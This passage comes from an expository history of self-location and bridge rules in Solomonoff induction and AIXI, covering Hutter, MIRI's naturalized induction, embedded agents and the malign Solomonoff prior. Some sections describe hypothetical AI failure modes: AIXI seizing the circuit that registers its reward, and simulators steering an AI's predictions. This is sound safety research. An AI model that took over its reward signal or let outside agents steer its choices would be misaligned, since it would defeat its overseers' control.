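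With equal weights, Boltzmann brains are a problem again, because any theory that predicts enough of them implies that its own readers are probably Boltzmann brains. Azhar and colleagues argue that one should reject such theories, whereas UDASSA allows them and gives the brains little weight. Their treatment covers only universes of finite volume. For infinite ones, they rely on a future solution to cosmologists' measure problem, which is how to define probabilities when everything happens infinitely often. As Dai remarked to Bostrom, no ordinary probability distribution gives infinitely many matching observers equal shares, which limits what that solution can be.

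## 2010: Hutter's rule for comparing theories of different sizes

Dai and Finney used description length to weight observers, while Marcus Hutter used it to choose between theories of physics. He needed a way to penalize theories that contain too much. A theory in which everything happens somewhere fits any data, because some part of its world matches whatever an observer has seen. But it predicts nothing, because every possible continuation of those data also happens somewhere.

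Hutter presented the argument in February 2010 at a conference for the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's 80th birthday. *Observer localization in multiverse theories* (2011) gave a short version. He called such a theory a "theory of nothing" and placed it at the end of a historical trend. Young children see themselves as the center of the world. Later models put the Earth at the center, then the Sun, and then made the Sun one star among billions in a universe that may be one of many. Each step enlarged the world and left the observer in a more arbitrary place. The early steps greatly improved prediction, but Hutter argued that the trend, if it continues far enough, reduces predictive power to zero.

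### Two theories that contain everything

Hutter's extreme case is the binary counter that had puzzled members of the everything-list. Its numerals 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on can be joined together to form 11011100101... The decimal version is called Champernowne's number, and here the name also refers to the binary version. The whole history of the universe could be coded as a single string of bits, like the file of an extremely detailed film. If that string is finite, it occurs somewhere in Champernowne's number, which therefore contains a perfect description of our universe.

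The number is useless for prediction because every pattern of $n$ bits occurs in it with the same long-run frequency, $2^{-n}$. Whatever pattern an observer has seen so far is therefore followed by a 0 as often as by a 1.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a less artificial theory of this kind in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997). He described a program that runs every computable universe by going through all possible programs in order. It gives the first program every second step of computing time, the next one every second remaining step, and so on. This method, called dovetailing, eventually reaches every moment of every computable universe, even though some of the programs never stop.

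Schmidhuber titled one section "All universes are cheaper than just one". The program that runs them all is very short, but almost every individual history is so irregular that no program much shorter than the history itself can produce it. A program for a single history must include any random noise in that history, which a program for all histories doesn't need to do. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* illustrates the same point with a program that prints every possible book in order, which is much shorter than one that prints only *Romeo and Juliet*.

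Schmidhuber found the larger set-up more attractive because it is simpler. Hutter replied that its simplicity is no help to an observer who doesn't know which universe is theirs. Finding that out means finding the program for our own universe, which physicists were already trying to do.

### The rule

Hutter's remedy was to include the observer's description in the length of the theory. He split a hypothesis into two programs. The universe program $q$ generates a world $u$, and the observer program $s$ reads that world and extracts a stream of observations $o$:

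$$U(q) = u, \qquad U(s,u) = o$$

Among all pairs whose stream matches the true observations so far, the rule selects the one with the smallest

$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s)$$

A single wrong bit disqualifies a pair. To forecast, the observer keeps running the winning pair and reads what it outputs next. Hutter used a video camera as his observer to avoid arguments about human minds. The program $s$ contains the camera's position and orientation and how it records, so it combines the index and the bridge rule. He called the pair a complete and subjective theory of everything, subjective because two cameras in the same world share $q$ but need different versions of $s$.

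Other versions of the simplicity principle exclude theories of nothing by definition. *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor* (2025) describes the general idea as choosing the shortest program that generates all the observed data and nothing else. Hutter's rule allows a program to generate any amount of other data, provided that the hypothesis also includes the bits for finding the observed data in the output.

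| Theory | Universe program $q$ | What the observer program $s$ must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Champernowne's number | Shortest | The whole history of the universe, written out |
| All computable universes | Short | A conventional theory of physics, and the observer's place in that world |
| Known physics | Longest | The observer's place in that world |

Champernowne's number drops from first to last because, as Finney had explained, an index into the counter's output is about as long as the string it locates. For instance, the pattern 10110011 is the 179th numeral in the sequence, and 179 in binary is 10110011.

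The multiverse of all programs does much better. Let $(q,s)$ be any ordinary complete theory, and let $\check q$ be the program that runs everything. The matching observer program is $rqs$, where $r$ is a routine that separates one universe from the interleaved output. The text of $q$ tells $r$ which universe to separate, and $s$ then extracts the observations as before. The total is

$$\text{Length}(\check q) + \text{Length}(rqs) = \text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s) + O(1)$$

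where $O(1)$ stands for a constant, the combined length of $\check q$ and $r$. If that constant is 200 bits, a theory of 16,000 bits becomes one of 16,200, and a theory of a million bits also grows by 200. The multiverse version always loses to the ordinary theory inside it, but the two make identical predictions, so no observation will ever depend on the choice.

Hutter's verdict on Champernowne's number assumes that $s$ contains the universe written out in full, but the rule doesn't require this. An observer program could instead contain the laws of physics, compute the universe from them and ignore Champernowne's number. The total would then be only a constant longer than the ordinary theory, as it is for the multiverse. The counting program still loses, because the bits used for prediction have to be counted somewhere in the total, but the rule barely constrains whether they are in $q$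 or in $s$. This weakens Hutter's tentative suggestion that a non-trivial $q$ in the best pair might be evidence for an objective world. Moving all of $q$ into $s$ changes the total by only a few bits, and the choice of universal machine can change it by as much.

Hutter also argued that shorter theories are more likely to predict correctly. Suppose we live in the multiverse of all programs and are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to $L$ bits long. If the shortest program that fits our data has $l$ bits, up to $L-l$ bits of unread junk can be added to its end without changing its output. About $2^{L-l}$ programs therefore produce the same output, while a rival ten bits longer has about a thousandth as many equivalents. Unlike the sampling in the doomsday argument, this sampling includes every location, with or without life. For simplicity, though, Hutter derived the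 result for an observer who sees the entire universe. The derivation supports counting the length of $q$, but counting the length of $s$ at the same rate depends on his further assumption that the observer program is also random.

### The price of a large universe

To estimate how many bits it takes to locate a person, Hutter imagined sorting the stars by the date they formed. With about $10^{11}$ galaxies of $10^{11}$ stars each, and roughly three times as many stars over all of history as exist now, specifying the Sun's place in the list takes $\log_2(3\times10^{22})$, or about 75 bits. Picking Earth out of eight planets takes 3 more bits, and picking one human out of 7 billion takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits.

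Hutter then roughly estimated the size of known physics. The equations of the standard model of particle physics and gravity fit on one line, and their twenty or so measured constants fill the rest of the page. Explaining the symbols takes a second page, and the underlying mathematics a third. A working program might take ten pages, or about 20,000 bytes, and Hutter conjectured that the shortest program could be a tenth of that. This gives a range of 16,000 to 160,000 bits, so 111 bits adds less than one percent.

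Commenters on the LessWrong post *Estimating the Kolmogorov complexity of the known laws of physics* discussed a much lower guess of about 500 bits. One suggested that it came from the number of possible universes in string theory, which the commenter put at $2^{500}$. If self-location takes 111 bits, that is more than a fifth of the 500 bits.

A handicap of 111 bits means odds of about $2.6\times10^{33}$ to 1 against a large universe under the Solomonoff prior, whether the laws take 500 bits or 160,000, so neither ratio decides whether to accept it. To make up those bits, the large-universe theory must have simpler laws or predict more of the data correctly. Hutter extended his rule to measure both. For a theory that makes mistakes, he added the length of a table that corrects them.

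His example was the set of astronomical tables available in 1600. The geocentric model describes what people on Earth see more or less directly, so its observer program $s_G$ is simple. The heliocentric model needs a longer one, $s_H$, to convert positions around the Sun into positions in Earth's sky. If both models were perfect, the heliocentric one would win only if

$$\text{Length}(q_G) - \text{Length}(q_H) > \text{Length}(s_H) - \text{Length}(s_G)$$

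Specifying Earth as one of eight planets adds 3 bits to the right-hand side, and the conversion adds more. The left-hand side contains all the epicycles that the old model needed and the new one doesn't. Greater accuracy also shortens a theory's correction table. Getting two more binary digits right in each of 56 recorded positions would save 112 bits, enough to offset Hutter's entire index.

In the earlier example of World A and World B, the clumsier laws won because they put the agent in a default position. A similar rival to modern cosmology would have to put us at the center of a small world and still reproduce the light that reaches us from the stars it leaves out. Its laws would have to generate that light, or a table would have to list it, and either would probably take far more than 111 bits. This is the best reason to accept Hutter's conclusion that the large universe justified its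 extra bits, and it holds even if his figures are somewhat inaccurate.

### What the 111 bits leave out

An index of 75 bits finds the Sun only if the program already has a list of stars. The output of $q$ is something like the values of quantum fields at every point, with no labels. The observer program therefore needs separate routines to recognize stars, planets and human beings. The last section called these search routines $c$, and Hutter gave no figure for them. A star might have a fairly short definition in terms of mass and heat, but it is much harder to see how a short definition could separate humans from everything else made of atoms. Hutter's 7 billion also counts only people alive at the time, so the program must include the date. Picking one person out of everyone ever born, roughly 100 billion people, would take 37 bits instead of 33.

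Hutter mentioned coordinates as an alternative that takes somewhat more bits. Specifying a point in the observable universe to the nearest meter and a time to the nearest second takes about 330 bits. But Earth travels around the Sun at 30 kilometers a second, so an observer leaves any fixed point almost at once, and $s$ would need to track them. It would also have to define the coordinates, since general relativity has no preferred set.

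A bigger universe adds little to the index but makes exact copies of the observer more likely. The physicists Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, started from the possibility of such copies and reached a conclusion close to Hutter's. They distinguished third-person predictions, about what the universe contains, from first-person predictions, about what we will see. If our data occur in several places, a theory $T$ alone gives only third-person predictions. First-person predictions also require a "xerographic distribution" $\xi$, which gives the probability, for each copy, that we are that copy. Experiments then test $T$ and $\xi$ together.

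Their toy universe goes through a series of cycles, each either red or blue, and each has some chance of containing an observer. In one theory every cycle is red, in another only half are, and we see red. With 1,000 cycles and a 2 percent chance of an observer in each, both theories give a probability above 99.99 percent that someone sees red, so that fact hardly distinguishes them. If we also assume that we are equally likely to be any of the observers, the all-red theory becomes twice as likely relative to its rival.

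An index of $k$ bits corresponds to a xerographic probability proportional to $2^{-k}$, but Srednicki and Hartle didn't want description length, or any other principle, to fix $\xi$ in advance. In a companion paper, *The Xerographic Distribution* (2010), they considered a theory with one ordinary observer and many Boltzmann brains that share our data. If all the observers get equal weight, the theory predicts that our surroundings will almost certainly stop making sense within seconds. When that doesn't happen, one can reject the theory or keep it and change the weights, and Srednicki and Hartle saw no reason to insist on rejecting it.

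Copies also show a weakness in choosing only the shortest pair. If two copies with different futures have indices of 400 and 401 bits, Hutter's rule gives the first copy's future a probability of one, while weighting both pairs by length gives it two thirds. Hutter acknowledged this problem with using a single program and recommended the weighted average of the Solomonoff prior instead.

Hutter also counted the bits needed to specify random events. If a theory gives the observations a probability $P$, he added $-\log_2 P$ bits to its total, and he noted that this makes every quantum theory enormously longer. A many-worlds theory avoids the noise term but needs an index for the observer's branch, which takes the same number of bits if it follows the Born rule. Counting noise therefore makes neither kind of theory shorter than the other, just as Schmidhuber's saving on noise disappears once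 the hypothesis has to locate an observer.

Hutter's formula covers the translation of physics into sensor readings, because $s$ has to output the camera's actual bits. His numerical figures leave out this translation because he set perception aside before making them. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, renamed Hutter's observer localization "observation localisation and extraction" because the program must find a brain in space and time and also extract the relevant information from a highly redundant description of its particles. Leuenberger added that the stream from the sensory nerves may not be the right thing to extract. Damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even if the signal from the eyes stays the same, so he used the state of the whole brain instead. The length of $s$ therefore also depends on what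 counts as an observation.

Nobody has measured the length of this translation. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel thought it was probably longer than the laws of physics, which would make self-location more than half of the total instead of under one percent. Suppose it takes 20,000 bits. Two physical theories that need the same translation, as the standard model and string theory might, both include those 20,000 bits, so the comparison between them doesn't change. The case for a large universe probably survives too, since data as plentiful as the webcam's could soon offset 20,000 bits. Comparisons between hypotheses that fit the data equally well would change more. On Hutter's figures, a hypothesis with a simpler way of getting from the same physics to the same readings could save at most 111 bits, but with a long translation it could save thousands.

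## 2012 onward: the rule that links physics to sensor readings

From 2012 onward, several researchers argued that an agent needs hypotheses about how the state of the world turns into sensor readings, just as it needs hypotheses about physics. Hutter's observer program extracts the same signal from a video camera that never breaks, for as long as the world runs. AIXI, his ideal learning agent, has an equally permanent connection to its environment. Real machines overheat, lose sensors and fall, and each of these events changes how the state of the world turns into readings or stops the readings altogether.

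Many of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. In posts from 2013 and 2014, Rob Bensinger of MIRI called the project "naturalized induction", meaning learning by an agent that treats itself as a physical part of the world it learns about. He used the term "bridge hypothesis" for a belief about the bridge rule that the agent can doubt and revise.

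### A body that cannot break

Bensinger illustrated the complaint with two machines that exchange bits: Alice, the agent, and Everett, which represents everything else. Each machine's output appears on the other's input tape. Alice's bridge rule is that a 0 from Everett reaches her as a 0 and a 1 as a 1. This rule takes almost no bits to specify, and no evidence can change it. But a volcano harms a robot by melting it, not by sending it bits, and a pill that erases memories would alter Alice's work tape without sending anything through her input tape.

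AIXI has the same arrangement, and Bensinger expected this to make it behave badly. It might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen, because every hypothesis it considers predicts further sensor readings after the impact. Eliezer Yudkowsky had named this the anvil problem. AIXI would also see no point in protecting or upgrading its processor, since it assumes it will keep choosing actions the same way whatever happens to the hardware. And because it values only its reward signal, it would take over the circuit that registers rewards as soon as it understood how the circuit worked.

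One possible repair is to add programs that halt, so that AIXI can consider the hypothesis that its readings will end. Bensinger replied that the instruction to halt takes extra bits, and that an agent still running has seen nothing to rule out the shorter programs that continue. As with World A and World B, only the lengths of the hypotheses then make one more probable than the other. If halting on impact took ten extra bits, AIXI would give odds of about 1,000 to 1 that it would survive the anvil.

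AIXI couldn't consider a copy of itself even with more computing power, because it is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per action. It needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps to choose each action, which for $l = 1000$ is more than $10^{300}$. AIXItl is longer than $l$ bits, so it can't consider an exact copy of itself either.

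### An agent that its environment computes

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already removed the boundary in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their definition, the environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits how much time and memory it has. Designers choose a starting program $\pi$ of at most $l$ bits and place it in the world. From then on, the environment determines what the program turns into and what it does. In simplified notation, the most intelligent program is

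$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\ell(\pi)\le l}\ \mathbf{E}_\rho\big[u(\text{the history that follows from } \pi)\big]$$

where $u$ measures how good a history is, and $\rho$ is the designers' probability distribution over what the environment will do. The anvil needs no special treatment here. A program that drops one on itself becomes rubble, the rest of the history goes badly, and the program gets a low score.

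In the most extreme version, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. They grant that this version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. It also doesn't resolve self-location. All the knowledge about the world is in $\rho$, which belongs to the designers. The formula picks out the best program from the outside and doesn't explain how that program should work out which part of the world it is or which physical events are its readings.

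### Cai and the colored tiles

Bensinger approached the problem from the agent's side, using a very small world. An agent called Cai sees cyan, yellow and magenta in groups of four. So far it has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and it wants to predict the next group. Cai assumes that it is the black tile in the middle of a three-by-three grid, that every tile is white, gray or black, and that fixed laws determine how the shades change. Under this hypothesis, the four colors in a group correspond to the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. Diagonal neighbors don't affect each other, so Cai never observes the corners directly.

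These assumptions fix the index, leaving only the laws and the bridge rule unknown. Hypothesis A has a simple bridge rule, in which black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and gray tiles look magenta. Cai can use this rule to decode everything it has seen.

| Reading | South | West | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYYM | Black | White | White | Gray |
| CYYY | Black | White | White | White |
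| CYCM | Black | White | Black | Gray |
| CYYY | Black | White | White | White |

The laws then have to produce this pattern, and they are complicated. Although the second and fourth readings are identical, the fifth will repeat the third only if the corners have the right shades, which Cai has to infer from the laws.

Hypothesis B has a more complicated bridge rule, so its laws can omit most of the complexity in A's. Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colors, but they differ on what shades the tiles have, how the shades change, and which colors Cai will see next. The choice of bridge rule therefore affects Cai's physics and its forecasts, and nothing Cai has seen so far can settle it.

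Bensinger didn't count the bits, but they are easy to estimate. There are six ways to match three shades with three colors, so a rule like A's takes about 2.6 bits. A rule with a separate matching for each of the four directions has 1,296 forms and takes about 10.3 bits. If the edges of the grid wrap around, so that every tile has four neighbors, and rotating or reflecting the neighbors makes no difference, a complete table of laws has 63 entries and takes about 100 bits. Switching to the more elaborate bridge rule adds 7.8 bits, so it shortens the total if it removes at least eight bits from the laws.

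### Why the bridge rule cannot do all the work

If the bridge rule carried no complexity penalty, Cai could make its physics arbitrarily simple. Bensinger's extreme case is a universe consisting of a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some piece of a rich experience. For Cai, the equivalent is a grid on which nothing ever happens and a bridge rule that lists the colors one by one.

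Such a list is short at first, since sixteen colors take about 25 bits, far fewer than a full table of laws. But the list grows by 6.3 bits with every reading while the laws stay the same length, so from the seventeenth reading onward it is longer than hypothesis A would be even with a full 100-bit table. The list also doesn't help Cai predict the next reading, because each of the 81 combinations of four colors would add the same number of bits. Under the Solomonoff prior, a bit in the bridge rule lowers a hypothesis's probability as much as a bit in the laws, and that alone rules out the apricot once there are enough data.

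Penalizing the bridge rule's complexity too heavily causes the opposite error. An agent that insisted on a very simple rule would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states, since then nothing would need translating. Bensinger didn't offer a formula for the right balance. The Solomonoff prior provides one by minimizing the combined length of the world model and the bridge rule, though a change of universal machine could reverse a difference of eight bits.

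Moving code from Hutter's universe program to his observer program doesn't change the predictions. But hypotheses A and B contain different code, so choosing between them changes what Cai expects to see.

Bensinger thought it unsafe for designers to fix the bridge rule in advance, because they would need to be certain both of the true physics and of how the agent's states arise from it, and because the rule changes whenever the hardware does. A revisable rule also lets an agent reason about damage to itself without being specifically programmed to. Suppose the agent Cai wants as many gray tiles as possible and learns that its left side contains its sensor and its right side its motor. It can then work out that without the sensor it would act on worse beliefs and make fewer gray tiles, which gives it a reason to protect the sensor. It can also consider hypotheses in which a falling anvil would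 end its color perceptions altogether.

An agent still has to keep its data distinct from the things that cause them. As a warning, Bensinger cited TALE-SPIN, a 1976 story-writing program that treated gravity as a character. In one story, an ant falls into a river and a friend pulls it out. Because gravity had moved the ant into the river, the program's rules put gravity in the water too, and the story ends with "Gravity drowned" because gravity had no friend there to pull it out.

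One reader objected that bridge rules bring back the division they are supposed to remove. In an AI made of gears and pulleys, nothing physical separates the parts that process information from the rest of the world. People draw that line when they describe the machine, but without it a bridge rule has nothing to connect. Bensinger agreed that the boundary is fuzzy and a matter of convenience, but he had no method for drawing it. In the same discussions, some readers suggested that Dai's updateless decision theory already solved the problem, since an agent that chooses a whole policy doesn't need to know which observer it is. The reply was that such an agent still needs a prior over universes and a way to recognize which processes in a universe run the same computation as it does.

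### What a learner can find out about its own hardware

Three anonymous AIXI specialists commented on Bensinger's case, and one responded in detail. That specialist saw no real difference between having no more observations and seeing black forever with a fixed reward, and said AIXI can certainly consider the second. The specialist also argued that any learner, human or artificial, may do something fatal before learning that it is fatal, and that no agent completely understands its own workings or needs to in order to learn that anvils are dangerous.

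This reply weakens the argument about the extra bits for halting. If AIXI's best hypothesis is a simulation of the physical world, the simulated anvil crushes the simulated camera and the signal stops. That prediction follows from the laws without an additional instruction, and AIXI could test it by watching other cameras break. Adding ten bits would be justified only if the end of the readings were an exception to the laws. But the value of the fixed reward still matters a great deal. The specialist acknowledged that it might be the worst possible or neutral, and an agent that expects a neutral reward after its destruction might prefer that to an unpleasant life.

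The specialist also discussed changes to the chip. Suppose that after step 718 something rewires the robot so that the command for the left arm moves the right one. AIXI will believe that it gave the command for the left arm, see the right arm move, and adjust, because a world in which commands have changed their effects is still a computable environment. The same is true of a world in which the sensors are scrambled in any computable way. AIXI can therefore learn a new bridge rule after an accident, as long as the accident doesn't affect how it chooses.

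Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, argued about the remaining case with a commenter in 2014, using the example of heat that causes errors in the agent's memory. In his view, AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory match its calculations, but it would not believe that changing the memory could change the calculations. He said AIXItl "wouldn't pay a penny" to keep a cosmic ray from corrupting its code.

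The commenter tried to refute this by imagining that one of the agent's hypotheses was a program simulating the whole room, including the robot, the camera, the circuit board and the processor's waste heat. Such a program seems to contain everything AIXI needs to know about its body. But when AIXI makes a prediction, it supplies its chosen action at every step, replacing whatever voltage the simulated processor would have sent to the motors. The simulation therefore includes the world's effect on the sensors, but not the sensors' effect on the motors through the processor. Even if a laser cut the simulated processor in half, the simulated robot would continue to act sensibly. The commenter then conceded that there was a Cartesian boundary, but was less sure that AIXI works this way after a later reading of Hutter's definition.

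By then the two sides agreed on most of the facts. A Solomonoff learner outside a computable world will learn a perfect model of it, given enough data. One inside the world can't represent it exactly, since it would have to represent itself, but it can still learn a great deal about its sensors, its motors and the dangers around it. It does lose the guarantee of optimal behavior. Hutter's proofs for AIXI already assumed that an agent can recover from its mistakes, but an agent crushed by an anvil can't. Soares accepted the way a Solomonoff learner updates on evidence. He questioned its prior, and whether improving approximations of AIXI would ever produce a capable agent in the real world.

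The dispute also depended on how AIXItl is connected to a body. If its output goes to the motors, it can't rewrite its own program, and it loses games in which rewriting would help. If its output goes to its own program instead, it is no longer AIXItl, and the theorems about AIXItl no longer apply to it.

Soares tried to state the open questions precisely in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015). The first problem is induction, in which an agent must use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains the agent and computes it. The second is interaction, in which the agent must learn to achieve complicated goals in that universe. Solomonoff and Hutter had formalized both problems for an agent outside the universe. Formalizing them for an embedded agent also requires a prior over universes that contain the agent and a way to find its sensor readings in each of them,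 and Soares had neither.

### Predicting one's own actions

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions along with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter found that people generally assumed this would fail but had not proved it. They defined an agent called joint AIXI, whose hypotheses print the entire history of alternating actions and percepts (a percept is an observation together with a reward). After a history $h$ and an action $a$, its probability for the percept $e$ is

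$$\frac{M(hae)}{M(ha)}$$

where $M$ is the Solomonoff prior over whole histories. The agent then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In ordinary AIXI, an action is an input that says nothing about which environment is real. In joint AIXI it is evidence, and the hypotheses that predicted it gain weight.

Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes exactly how it chooses actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They used a simple test environment where each percept copies the action before it. Even so, for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the copy repeatedly falls short of one by at least some fixed amount. Its probability for the whole correct sequence of percepts goes to zero. The proof adapts a theorem about sequence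 prediction that Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane published in 2011.

AIXI's usual prior can't fail in this way. If the copying environment takes 20 bits to describe, that prior gives the correct percepts a total probability of at least about one in a million, no matter how long the sequence is or who picks the actions. This lower bound doesn't apply to a hypothesis that also has to account for strange actions.

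Wyeth and Hutter also proved that a small change, called normalization, repairs the failure whenever the environment is deterministic. In the Solomonoff prior, the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than one, because some programs stop printing. One can interpret the missing amount as the chance that the history ends. Normalization divides each of these probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one. The predictor's probability for the correct percept then approaches one, even against an adversary.

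The original predictor's lasting error is therefore to assign the missing probability to the hypothesis that the history is about to end. If the probability went to wrong percepts instead, normalization wouldn't remove the error. This bears on the dispute about the anvil, because the standard prior includes a kind of death, and an agent using it in the copying environment can expect death far too often. Normalization prevents these false predictions by giving the end of the history a probability of zero. An agent that uses normalization can still expect endless black after the anvil, as the anonymous specialist proposed, but not an end to its observations.

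Despite these results, joint AIXI might behave well if someone could run it, because it picks its own actions and may never produce a sequence as perverse as the adversary's. Wyeth and Hutter leave that question open, along with what happens in environments that involve chance.

### Universes that contain the predictor

Another approach is to enlarge the set of hypotheses until it includes the agent. In 2015 MIRI researchers did this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about whether the probability that a program will print a given output is above some threshold. The program can itself consult the oracle. To avoid contradictions, the oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold. A version of AIXI that uses the oracle belongs to the same class of computation as its hypotheses, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like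 itself. Wyeth and Hutter think the approach is excellent and perhaps underrated, partly because a program could approximate some of these oracles by repeatedly improving its guesses. But they consider it seriously limited because it still describes an agent with unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues developed this line of work into a general theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They define a "universe" as a process that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent assigns each universe a prior weight and updates the weights on its own actions as well as its percepts. Its predictions about its own actions form its self-model. If the true universe has some positive weight, a condition they call a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge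 to the correct probabilities.

This condition is difficult to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose behavior depends on its predictions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists, using an oracle that answers questions of the form "is the probability of this bit, after this string, greater than $p$?" The probability comes from a weighted average of all programs that can query the oracle, so the oracle's answers depend on programs that depend on its answers. They show that at least one set of answers is self-consistent. The tradeoff is that their agent can query the oracle only a limited number of times per action, and so can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, whereas the older reflective oracles allow unlimited planning.

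They also found that an agent with a Solomonoff prior can't treat itself and its environment as unrelated. Let $K(\pi)$ be the description length of the agent's policy, $K(\nu)$ that of its environment, and $K(\lambda)$ that of the universe that combines them. The extra weight the prior gives to the combination, measured in bits, is roughly

$$K(\pi) + K(\nu) - K(\lambda)$$

plus a constant. Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits, and the environment takes 1,050 because it contains a second agent with the same policy. A single program can write the shared policy once and produce the whole universe in, say, 1,060 bits. The combination is then 990 bits shorter than the two descriptions added together. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this saving has no upper limit, whichever universal machine one uses.

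As a result, the agent expects others like itself to act as it does. If two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will too. Carlsmith had worried that sharing code between the world and the part that locates an observer would make the prior favor absurd choices of observer. Here, similar code sharing leads to the sensible conclusion that similar programs behave similarly, but the prior favors shared code whether the result is sensible or absurd.

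The self-location cost remains in this theory. Each universe generates a history from one particular agent's point of view, so a program that produces the history by simulating a physical world still needs a bridge rule and an index. The bridge rule is longer than before because it has to read off the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

The theory also doesn't settle Bensinger's original complaint. Meulemans and colleagues state that they don't consider cases where the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy. Their universes could include a blow to the head that makes the agent's actions erratic, since actions are part of what a universe generates. But an agent that plans without limit replaces its predicted future actions with the best ones it can find, so it ignores the damage just as AIXI does. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead and relies on its self-model after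 that could in principle take the damage into account. It would first have to learn what such blows do, presumably by seeing them happen to others.

### Do the bits count against a theory of mind?

Bridge rules also come up in the debate about consciousness. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (SI is Solomonoff induction), a LessWrong post from November 2025, examines an argument from a talk by a writer called cube_flipper. Computationalists hold that what it is like to be a brain depends only on the computations the brain performs, so a perfect digital simulation would have the same experiences. The post contrasts this with what it calls physicalism, the view that experience is some fairly simple physical phenomenon, such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic field.

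In this argument, a model of the world has three parts: physics, a "phenomenal bridge" that gives the experience present in any region of space and time, and a pointer to the region that is you. These correspond to the world program, the bridge rule and the index. Any bridge has to find something in the physics, but a computationalist bridge must also interpret it. It may have to recognize logic gates in the electrical components, machine code in the gates, and a program in the machine code, and each layer takes more bits. If two bridges fit a person's experience equally well, the Solomonoff prior favors the shorter one. The last step is to assume that the bridge you should use for yourself is also the correct theory of everyone's consciousness.

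The post's author has computationalist sympathies and finds the conclusion hard to accept, but also finds the argument hard to dismiss. The weakest premise may be that computationalist bridges are longer. They would not be much longer if there were a short, general definition of which computations a physical system performs. The author suspects that one exists but considers the problem unsolved, and notes that the correct definition might not be computable, in which case no program could use it. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent searches the world for its own program, contains one candidate definition.

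A commenter pointed out that the comparison could change for someone who kept moving to new hardware. A physicalist bridge would need a new piece for each kind of hardware, while a computationalist one would describe the same computation throughout. If each piece took 2,000 bits and a general computationalist bridge took 5,000, the computationalist bridge would be shorter from the third kind onward. The author was sympathetic, but expected a physicalist to answer that the experience would change with the hardware, or that the person would be wrong to think it had stayed the same.

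Another commenter asked what counts as the data, which is probably the most damaging question for the argument. Before a Solomonoff learner can compare hypotheses about an experience, someone has to encode the experience as a string of bits. A physicalist might include details of the electromagnetic field that a computationalist would leave out as noise, so the choice of encoding settles much of the dispute before anyone counts the bits. Both sides can agree on a string that contains only what a camera or a nerve delivers, but then the shortest bridge is just the shortest rule for getting from physics to that signal. Leuenberger's point about the visual cortex applies here, because the same signal from the eyes can accompany different experiences.

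## 2016: how simulators could offer a cheaper self-location

If it takes thousands of bits to translate physics into camera readings, a hypothesis that avoids the translation starts with a large advantage. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who had earlier used description length to weight observers, argued that such hypotheses exist and that intelligent beings may have an interest in creating them. His post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* considers an agent that predicts its observations with the Solomonoff prior. Some programs in that prior generate worlds whose inhabitants could make an easily described part of their world reproduce the agent's observations. A simulator hypothesis generates such a world and reads its predictions from that part. A prior is malign if it gives these hypotheses enough weight for the simulators to influence the agent's predictions.

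*Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) had already described a related danger. A distant superintelligence could simulate many AIs similar to one on Earth, and the AI on Earth could not tell whether it was one of them. If its goals referred to whoever was causing its sensory data, such as the programmers at its keyboard, it might conclude that the simulators were the cause. This version relies on the number of copies, whereas Christiano's argument can work with a single copy if that copy's location has a short description.

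### Why the shortest program might take a detour

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) introduced the idea with an imaginary programming language called python^10. Outside quoted text, it deletes every letter or digit that doesn't appear ten times in a row, then runs what remains as ordinary Python. Writing a program of 1,000 letters and digits directly in python^10 takes 10,000. Putting the program in quotes and running it with exec, Python's command for running quoted text as code, takes only 1,040, because only the four letters of "exec" have to be repeated. Nearly every short program in python^10 therefore uses exec to run ordinary Python code, and if python^10 had safety features that Python lacks, nearly every short program would bypass them.

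Xu then considered how a program could predict what a particular person will type next. It could simulate the person and their immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe takes the most computation but may require the shortest program of the three, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now, and the Solomonoff prior doesn't penalize running time. The program would still have to locate one person's typing within the universe, and the instructions for doing so are probably very complicated. A fourth option is to simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and to read the typing from the place where they record it. If their universe is simple and the record is easy to find, this program could be the shortest of the four.

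### Christiano's argument in six steps

Christiano imagined that in 2020 someone builds a camera for an AI, which predicts the camera's signal with the Solomonoff prior and uses the predictions to make economically significant decisions.

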